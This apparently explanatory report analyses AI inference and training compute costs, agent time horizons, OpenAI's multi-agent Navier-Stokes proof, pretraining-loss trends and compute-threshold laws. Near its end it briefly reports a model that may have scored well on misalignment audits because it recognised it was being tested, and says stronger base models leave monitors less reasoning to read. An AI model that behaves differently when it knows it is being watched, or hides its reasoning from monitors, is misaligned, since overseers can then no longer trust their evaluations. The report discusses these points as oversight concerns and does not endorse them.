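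These figures are old, and they describe one company's first reasoning model, released in early 2025. They also measure a lab's one-time change from a model that answers quickly to one that reasons at length. Ord wanted to repeat the analysis for later generations but found that outsiders lack the data, because each public release mixes reinforcement learning with every other improvement. Even for Sonnet 3.7 the split is uncertain. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI put it at about half and half, although their "no thinking" version of the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one.

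Ord also doubts that labs can avoid the cost by doing more reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take about 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), gives this figure little weight because it comes from a few points on an unlabelled axis and better training methods can change how steeply scores rise. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with an older one.

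### What does an agent cost per hour?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do, based on how long a human expert would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks involve software.

Time horizons have grown exponentially, and Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines what that growth cost. Ord used a 2025 METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the spending per task, and divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly rate.

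| | Rate on easier terms | Rate near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (tasks of about 45 minutes) | $120 (tasks of two hours) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (tasks of an hour and a half) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

Ord concluded that the longest tasks were becoming possible well before they became affordable, and that METR's trend therefore overstated what companies could use in practice. Ord called the evidence moderate, noting that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from o1's prices, so the true rates could be several times lower. None of these models is still near the frontier.

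### Longer jobs or a worse deal?

Redwood Research replied with the distinction made at the start, between doing larger jobs and spending more compute on the same job. The important figure is the model's cost as a share of what a person would charge.

In this invented example, a person charges $120 an hour:

| | Job length for a person | Person's bill | Model's bill | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
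| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| New model A | 8 hours | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| New model B | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

Both new models can do jobs eight times as long as the old model could, and those longer jobs cost much more. Model A still costs the same fraction of what a person would charge as the old model did, so the lab could repeat the improvement. A 64-hour job would then cost $384, against $7,680 for a person. Model B costs ten times as much as the old model for each hour of human work. If its successor raised that cost tenfold again, the 64-hour job would cost $38,400, and customers would hire the person.

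Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 looked like model A. This was a judgement, as its charts used made-up data. Redwood allowed for exceptions, such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose results probably depended a lot on heavier inference.

Ord saw merit in Redwood's distinction between a harmless kind of growth and a harmful one, but wasn't sure it had found the right dividing line. On short tasks, Ord found METR's curves even better than Redwood supposed, with time horizons growing several times faster than spending. But the curves for several OpenAI models crossed, so an older model was sometimes cheaper than a newer one for the same task. Even where a newer model was better at every budget, its lowest hourly rate could still be higher than the older model's. Redwood replied, and Ord accepted, that METR's curves show what an agent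 has finished if it is cut off early, not the best it could do if told in advance that its budget was small.

METR's public run-by-run data support Redwood on the main question. A frontier model's successful attempts at tasks near its 50% time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share didn't rise from one model to the next. If a company had capped its spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task it could automate would still have doubled about every three months.

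The same data show why Ord's rates came out so high. GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 when it succeeded at a task of one to two hours, but it needed a budget of over $10 per task to reach its full time horizon on METR's chart, because its score also depended on occasional successes at much longer tasks. Dividing the budget for a four-hour task by a horizon of under two hours makes the work look much more expensive than it was.

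The 3% figure could also be skewed if models succeed mostly at cheap tasks. Including failed attempts made little difference to the cost for most models but raised it noticeably for early reasoning models such as o3, whose failed attempts were expensive.

Those runs date from spring 2026 or earlier. METR warned in May that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. No model met the standard on work that needs judgement and has no checkable answer.

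Doubling every 3.6 months means that the length of the longest job models can do grows about tenfold a year. Even if models keep costing the same share of a human wage, the cost of that job will also grow about tenfold a year. At $120 an hour, a human working week costs $4,800, and 3% of that is $144. Knowing whether the share has stayed at 3% for jobs that long would settle most of this argument.

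### Where extra spending runs out

A model can be cheap for the jobs it can do and still improve little with a bigger budget. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which hiring a person starts to produce more than spending the same money on an agent.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest among volunteers to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two of the main contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. METR then gave six models about $10,000 each to work on the problem alone. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvement distinguishable from random noise. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and the longest expenditure horizon was about $3,300.

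In METR's account, extra spending helps only until an agent has used up the kinds of improvement it can find, so two agents that each beat a person at $1,000 may not do twice as well as one. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent can quickly pick the fruit within its reach, but a second agent of the same height will find nothing left on those branches, while a person with a ladder can keep going. The evidence is only partly about inference, since running experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

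OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that can do more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research problems, with 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for each attempt. The model or expert chose the experiments, and a separate agent coded and ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best expert on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

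Jaffe and Sherburn think Opus might do substantially better with a budget as large as the humans', but they did not test this, and the apple-picking model gives some reason to doubt it. They also chose problems with quick feedback, which suits agents.

In their trends, the chip time that the best models need to match a given result has halved about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final result, compared with the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months. In Ord's terms, the curve is moving left quickly and its ceiling is rising more slowly. Ord had argued that a higher ceiling or a steeper slope would be more impressive than a shift to the left.

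How a customer divides the extra compute also matters. *Infrathon* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on speeding up AI software, comparing one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total chip time. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved a complete system. For small routines, the best of four short runs did slightly better than the long one. Astra gained from the long run on all six tasks, but Opus gained on only three. On larger jobs, continuing a long run evidently still helped more than starting again.

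### Paying once instead of every time

Another reply to Ord is that a lab can train its next model on the best answers from heavy inference, as in the loop mentioned earlier. The lab then pays for those answers only once.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 tries, and each try costs ten cents. If checking answers is free, each correct answer costs $10 on average. The lab could instead spend $1 million to collect 100,000 correct solutions and train its next model on them. If the new model succeeds on half its tries, a correct answer costs 20 cents on average. Excluding the cost of training, the savings cover the $1 million after about 102,000 questions.

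Reinforcement learning already works much like this, because it generates answers, checks them and adjusts the model towards the correct ones. Ord's figures for Sonnet 3.7 can therefore be read as an early test of the idea, with fairly disappointing results. Training raised the model's score by only 6 points at the same answer length, and the other 28 points required longer answers.

Later models have reached the same scores at lower cost. Epoch AI found that o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the 1,000-fold cost gap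 between o3 and a person on ARC-AGI would close in 3 to 4.3 years, somewhat sooner than Ord's five.

Besides the loop, better chips, more efficient software and better-trained base models contribute to falling costs. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be brittle and that they do unusually well on benchmarks, so costs may be falling more slowly than benchmarks imply.

The loop also needs a reliable way to check results, which exists for programs and proofs but not for most office work. Ord argues that this limits reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree longer thinking, to abilities that labs can score and care enough about to train. Inference costs may therefore fall fastest in maths and coding and stay high elsewhere.

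Customers who always want the newest ability will keep paying the high price, because the loop only lowers the cost of results that some model can already achieve. In 2026 Ord still expected progress to slow appreciably, but not until 2027.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI tried spending compute on a far larger scale in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. OpenAI's agents proved that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

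OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the effort:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents ran on an unreleased model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.
2. Different groups got different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove that they can break down.
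3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.
4. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more hours to put it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

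The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems together, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for the whole 88 hours, each wrote about 13 million tokens, or roughly 41 per second. That is close to Astra's normal speed, so they must have been writing almost constantly.

OpenAI hasn't published the cost of solving the problem, but its executives put it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would have cost $15 million at Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would have cost $6.5 million. This estimate excludes the text the agents read, which in the earlier programming job cost about as much as the text the agent wrote. It also uses the retail price of a different model,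 so the true cost to OpenAI could be well below or above it.

By the same method, the problem without viscosity took about 740 million output tokens, worth $37,000. The agents spent about 176 times as many agent-hours on Navier–Stokes, even though they already had the solution to the easier problem.

This is the best example so far of concentrated inference achieving something people had not, but it doesn't show how much the inference contributed. The model was new, and OpenAI replaced it with a better-trained version during the run. People chose where to send the agents and which ideas to share. They had also heard rumours that someone else had solved two Millennium problems, which made the attempt look more promising. The mathematicians behind those rumours used OpenAI's products, and OpenAI thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that its models had learned something from them. To isolate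 the effect of inference, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with 100 agents, or run GPT-6 Astra with 10,000, and it hasn't reported doing either.

Using many agents may also have helped get around a limit on how long one agent can usefully think. GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of about a million tokens, and an agent that writes more than that has to replace its earlier work with a summary. Ord guesses that longer thinking brings smaller gains after that point, which makes splitting the work between agents more competitive. If the unreleased model had a similar limit, each Navier–Stokes agent would have passed it more than ten times. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour.

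Redwood Research's test can't be applied here, because nobody knows what a person would charge for a proof that no person had found. Ord's worry about recurring costs doesn't apply either. Someone has to pay for a proof only once, and everyone can use it afterwards, so its cost is spread over all later use, as the cost of training is. The same is true of a faster algorithm or a piece of shared software. Most customer requests are different, since the answer to one firm's question about its own contract is of no use to the next firm.

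## Is compute shifting from training to use, and what does that do to scaling trends?

Serving customers probably takes a bigger share of the labs' compute than it did in 2024, though labs usually keep the split secret. Training hasn't stalled, and OpenAI's base models have improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. But the link between the size of a training run and the ability of the resulting model has weakened. Many trend lines and several laws rely on that link.

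### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and for training that never led to a product, and only a small part went to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

Use therefore accounted for under 30% of the total that year, well short of the "well over half" that the claim about inference requires. The share has probably risen since, but the rapid growth in agentic inference capacity described earlier is only weak evidence of that.

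In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. (A FLOP is one addition or multiplication.) Some of these models pushed the frontier forward. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

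A run of that size isn't very expensive by the labs' standards. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from a startup that builds coding models, puts a run with half of GPT-3's training compute at about $0.5 million on recent Nvidia systems. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost around $320 million at that rate. That is less than 5% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024.

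Anthropic still needs far more compute than its final training runs take. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post.

Those last two uses consist largely of in-lab inference, which blurs the line between training and use. Suppose a lab with 100,000 chips uses 40,000 to serve customers, 30,000 to run models that write training data or help its researchers, 20,000 for experimental training, and 10,000 to train the next release. Inference then occupies 70% of the chips, but only 40% serve customers, and that second figure is the one that matters for the forecast.

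It's getting harder to say what counts as a single training run, too. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes and training compute from public clues, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining the same base model and release versions of it along the way. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, it isn't obvious whether the compute for Fable 5.2 should include all the compute used for Fable 5.

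### Have training runs stopped growing?

Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. It reasoned that OpenAI got more for its money by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by pretraining a bigger one, and could not yet scale up reinforcement learning fast enough to use a huge budget well. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

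Anthropic's figure also suggests that growth slowed. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, and the compute used in frontier training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a new frontier model in mid-2026 would have needed about 2 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, 20 to 40 times the level that most of that year's Claude models stayed under.

The top tier is the most likely exception. Nesov, an outsider, guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, still far below the old trend, and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's next frontier model. A fivefold rise in about a year would be close to the old rate, though from a lower starting point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining that next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, so the run is planned.

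OpenAI probably scaled up in 2026 as well. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems in early 2026 with a model known as Spud. Several larger runs may have followed quickly because the chips were already there. We can't confirm this from OpenAI's public progress chart, which plots models by date and doesn't show how much compute each one used.

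### A sudden improvement in pretraining

That chart appeared on 22 November 2026 and shows pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it has never seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how the loss is calculated. The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability p the model gave to "chocolate", and takes −ln p. The loss is the average of these numbers over every token in the test text. A probability of 50% counts as 0.69 and one of 25% as 1.39, so a lower loss is better.

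OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that other techniques mostly draw on the intelligence that this simple process produces. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes loss as a measure that developers could share. The table lists OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability (geometric average) that the model gave the right token.

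| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | |

The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from 机器之心.

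From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points while the loss barely moved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Longer answers must have contributed too, as Ord's analysis suggests they did for Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. GPT-4.5 had a much bigger pretraining run than o3 and a better loss, but scored 12 points lower. Results like these explain why OpenAI was willing to pretrain less for GPT-5.

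Loss has the advantage of separating training from use. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower its loss, according to overfeed.news, so a lab can't improve loss by using more compute for inference.

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 released models, leaving out the one unreleased model in the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, ranging from roughly four to ten, because only a few models came out after the change.

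Bigger runs alone are unlikely to explain such a jump. Loss usually falls by smaller and smaller steps as a lab adds compute. On Magic's test of unseen code, three successive tenfold increases in training compute lowered loss from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, then 0.202, then 0.194. If OpenAI's loss suddenly falls faster, either its methods got much better or something is odd about the measurement.

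Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer one makes longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the curve could understate progress during the slow period. The newsletter's writer, Zvi Mowshowitz, doubts that an artifact explains the whole curve.

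Anthropic's data help here, because Kaplan published its losses in reply to Pachocki. Anthropic measures them differently, so its levels don't compare with OpenAI's, but its change of pace does:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
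| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the strongest internal model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice the old rate. Among released models alone, the fall was slower. The 2026 part of the curve, which 机器之心 describes as a steep drop, does look steep next to the flat stretch in 2024 and 2025, but it is nowhere near a sevenfold acceleration.

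That favours gw's explanation, in which OpenAI was catching up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, most of the jump was a one-off, and OpenAI's pace should slow once it has used up the backlog. The next few models will test this. The unreleased November model, at 0.732, shows no slowdown yet.

### Why popular models get more training and fewer weights

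A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights and the amount of training text. In 2022, DeepMind used one to work out how many weights and how much text give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The result was roughly 20 tokens per weight, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

The rule minimises the cost of training but leaves out the cost of use, so labs with many users train smaller models on more text than the rule implies. Researchers call this overtraining.

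Suppose a lab wants a model as good as one with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text, which follows the rule. In a simplified version of DeepMind's formula, a model with N weights and D training tokens has the same loss if

(500 billion / N)^(1/3) + (10 trillion / D)^(1/3) = 2

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs. Answering takes about 2 × N FLOPs per token. If customers put T tokens through the model over its lifetime, the total is

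6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

If T is 100 trillion, the model that follows the rule takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train and 10 × 10²⁵ to serve, for a total of 13 × 10²⁵. Halving the weights to 250 billion raises the first term in the loss formula from 1 to 1.26. To keep the loss the same, the second term has to fall to 0.74, which takes 24.7 trillion tokens of training text. Training compute rises to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, serving compute falls to 5 × 10²⁵, and the total falls by a third.

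The table gives the cheapest choice for three levels of use, with compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

| Lifetime tokens | Weights | Training text | Tokens per weight | Training compute | Serving compute | Saving against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 477 billion | 10.5 trillion | 22 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 100 trillion | 212 billion | 34 trillion | 160 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 35% |
| 1,000 trillion | 129 billion | 126 trillion | 970 | 9.7 | 25.8 | 65% |

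OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens in one week of November. These went to many models, and much of the input was probably cached text, which takes little compute to reread.

In this example, a thousandfold growth in customer use cuts training's share of total compute from 97% to 27%, but it also makes the training run three times as big. A shift of compute towards use therefore doesn't imply smaller training runs.

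The bottom row probably goes too far. It cuts the model to 26% of the size the rule recommends, and *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives an estimate of about 30% for the practical minimum. Another study found that an undersized model never learns the rare and difficult patterns in its training text, however much text there is, because common patterns use up its capacity. Other researchers reached 10,000 tokens per weight without harming the loss, so the limit is uncertain. The example also assumes the lab can find 126 trillion tokens of good text.

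Real models have moved in the direction expected from the arithmetic. Ruiloba Portilla compared published model sizes with the rule and found that models have been shrinking relative to it by about 42% a year, halving their relative size every 15 months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their model sizes, so the trend may not describe their models well.

Distillation is another way to make a small model better than its size would suggest. A model trained on ordinary text sees only the word that came next. A larger model can supply the probability of every possible next word, so the smaller one learns that "coffee" would also have been a likely end to "I really like" and that "gravel" would not. The lab pays for the large model once and can use it to train every smaller tier. Nesov guesses that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling the base model behind Mythos 5.

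This makes the top tier worth training even if few customers buy it. It also makes training compute harder to assign to individual models, because the small model depends on a training run that isn't counted in its own total.

### How quickly ability reaches the cheaper tiers

Anthropic's second-tier model overtook its top-tier model in about a month. Fable 5.1 came out in August with a score of 174.6 on Anthropic's capability index, and Opus 5.5 followed in September with 177.4 at 40% of the price. Opus also had a lower loss, 0.243 against 0.248, which means it started from a better base, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain its higher score. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 benefited from new pretraining methods that Anthropic found after it had pretrained Fable 5.

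The top tier regained the lead with Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. For customers, the lag between these two tiers is very short, and sometimes the lower tier is ahead.

The cheapest tier is further behind. In July, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, it said that Luna performed about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. That is a 17-fold fall in cost in a year. At Luna's price the day before the cut, the same task would have cost about 30% as much as on the older models, which is only a threefold fall.

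OpenAI also said that Luna beat Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. Fable 5 was less than two months old at the time. OpenAI chose the test, so this is much weaker evidence than a combined index, but it suggests that on some kinds of work the bottom of one lab's range can match the top of another's within two months of its release.

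Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index at a given score fell by a median of 73-fold a year. Weighting the estimates by their precision gives 32,000-fold, and leaving out one score level distorted by the very expensive o1 gives 27-fold. Epoch AI found that token prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. A forecast that relies on one of these numbers should probably include results for the others.

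Abilities reach smaller models so quickly partly because better methods and data help models of every size. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on many combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the gain is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly under twofold a year.

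The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Magic reports a larger gain at a larger scale. It says it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. Magic was comparing its own private recipe with public ones, on tests it selected.

Models also reach customers late. One of Anthropic's unreleased models had a loss of 0.238 in August, nearly the same as Fable 5.2, which came out later. Another scored 181.8 in September, two points above the best model Anthropic was selling two months later. A trend based on release dates therefore lags behind the models labs have, by a varying amount.

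### What a trend line leaves out

Trend charts usually plot the best model at each date. Epoch AI's list of record holders on its index includes o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's "Pro" versions spend extra compute on each answer, so the trend line combines gains from better models with gains from using more compute on the same model. The gain from extra compute can be small. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5 Pro 150.3, a difference well within the margin of error.

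The newer records are also close together. The uncertainty range is 153.0 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 153.7 to 159.7 for its successor, GPT-5.3 Codex. These estimates are precise enough to show a trend over several years, but not to judge whether one release sped it up.

For its own version of the index, Anthropic ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available configuration. This difference may explain part of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

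Most people also don't use the best model at its most expensive setting. Free ChatGPT users get Luna, and developers on OpenRouter mostly use open-weight models at a small fraction of the price. A chart of the best score available for ten cents a task would better reflect what these people use. It would probably have risen faster than the frontier line in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI cut Luna's price to a fifth in one day.

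Spending on OpenRouter rose in 2026 even as tokens got much cheaper, and Willison reports stories of companies surprised by how much their staff's use of AI was costing. Neither prices nor spending measures compute directly, because a token from a small model takes much less compute than a token from a large one.

### Laws that count training compute

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models by a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, including some that set records.

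McCandlish said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. The company expects the change to affect it more than most, because it believes its training is more efficient than its rivals'. That belief is hard to check because other labs keep their figures secret, but Anthropic is at least not asking for lighter regulation of itself, since the lower threshold would cover more of its own models.

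Kaplan goes further and suggests that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs in one run, even if nothing slowed its research down. If that is right, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would help only for a while.

A training-compute threshold can also miss capability that comes from inference. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute can compensate with about 25 times as much inference, although the token counts given for one science test, 1.6 million against 111,300, differ by only a factor of 14. At the estimated rate, a model trained with a thousandth of the threshold compute would need about 15,600 times the inference, and extra tokens stop helping long before that. Models with more training compute also did better at every inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes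 that thresholds are still useful. The analysis was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs, but its finding of diminishing returns matches Ord's and Artificial Analysis's data.

Training a model to reason is a bigger loophole. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it was worth up to ten times the training compute on some tests, although it adds little to the compute total. A reasoning model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs could then match an ordinary one trained with 3 × 10²⁶, and only the ordinary model would trigger the law.

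Counting inference as well wouldn't solve the problem, because compute totals could still miss important results. In one of the year's most important, OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. If their model used a trillion weights for each token, the writing took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, less than 0.3% of the legal threshold. Reading would add to that, but even ten times as much compute would be under 3% of the threshold.

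### Could a limit on loss replace a limit on compute?

Pachocki suggests that developers promise not to cross limits based on loss and other measurements until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Unlike a count of FLOPs, loss reflects improvements in data and methods.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

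Developers could also make their loss look worse without harming their products. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z. An auditor would spot that, but might miss a subtler change, such as a different training objective or an odd choice of text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a lab gives up nothing by reporting a high one. Making a model look worse on a broad test of ability is harder, because the lab has to either sell a worse product or lie.

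Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit as one measure among several. They worry more that labs would keep finding better training methods and hold them in reserve, so progress would jump as soon as someone lifted or broke the limit.

Kaplan's other objection bears directly on model ranges. If a law capped pretraining, labs would put their effort into small, cheap base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks that could be less safe. Anthropic's automated audits of its four current tiers gave these scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

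| Model, from smallest base model to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it recognised the test. One drawback of a stronger base model is that it can do more without writing out its reasoning, which gives people and monitoring software less to read.

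Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up the lab's own research. Both labs have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, with access to unreleased models. Those evaluators could see how a lab's best internal model compares with the ones it sells, which price lists, release dates and compute thresholds don't show.

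## Would this pattern rule out a singularity?

A tiered range would not rule out a singularity. A lab decides separately what to sell and what to run for its own research, so it could keep selling an orderly range of tiers during an intelligence explosion. A more serious reason to think an explosion unlikely is that the best AI may need too much inference compute. If so, the first very capable systems will have less effect than people expect, but AI might still speed up AI research on the chips a lab already has. Two groups tried to measure this effect in autumn 2026. One found it too weak for now to cause an explosion, and the other found it about as likely as not to be strong enough.

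### The argument in four steps

1. Labs make AI more capable mainly by spending more inference compute on each task.
2. Inference needs chips and power, and the supply of both grows at a limited pace.
3. The most capable systems will therefore be expensive, and only a few copies can run at once.
4. So AI progress will follow the supply of compute and can't run away.

Much of this reasoning comes from Toby Ord, who argued that copies of AI systems would be scarce but did not conclude that an intelligence explosion was impossible. The fourth step doesn't quite follow from the others, because it assumes that a chip does a fixed amount of work. If better software lets the same chip run ten times as many AI researchers, progress could speed up without new chips.

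### Does ability come mainly from inference?

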